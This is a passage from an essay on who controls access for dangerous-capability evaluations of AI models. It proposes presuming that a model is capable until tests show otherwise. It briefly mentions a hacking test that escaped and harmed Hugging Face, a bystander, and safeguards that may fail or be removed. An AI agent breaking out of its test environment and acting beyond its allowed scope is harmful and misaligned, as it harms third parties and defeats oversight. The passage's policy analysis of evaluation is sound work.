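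The people who decide on access bear only part of that risk. If an evaluator leaks a secret, the developer loses the most. If a hacking test escapes, it can harm a bystander, as it harmed Hugging Face, which had no say in how OpenAI ran its test. If a test misses a dangerous ability, the public may suffer. So even a developer deciding on access in good faith has more reason to worry about leaks than about false negatives.

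The dispute about the deployed system is partly of this kind too. Cen and Alur are right that querying a product is a good way to learn what it does. But an evaluator who tests only the product accepts the risk that its safeguards will later fail or that someone will remove them.

Cen and Alur's analysis suggests a way to move some of that risk back to the developer. If an auditor presumes that a system complies with the rules until the evidence shows otherwise, the company gains by disclosing little. They think the New York hiring law can encourage employers in this way to release as little data as possible. If the auditor instead presumes that the system doesn't comply, the company has a reason to supply evidence.

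For dangerous capabilities, the second presumption would mean treating a powerful new model as capable until good tests indicated otherwise. A developer that wanted to justify release by arguing that the model lacked these capabilities would have to let evaluators use a helpful-only version and, for the most serious risks, fine-tune it. A developer that accepted the presumption could skip trying to prove inability and let evaluators concentrate on whether its safeguards work. This would also avoid some of the most hazardous tests, such as running an unrestricted hacking agent, because evaluators wouldn't need to establish an ability the developer had already conceded.
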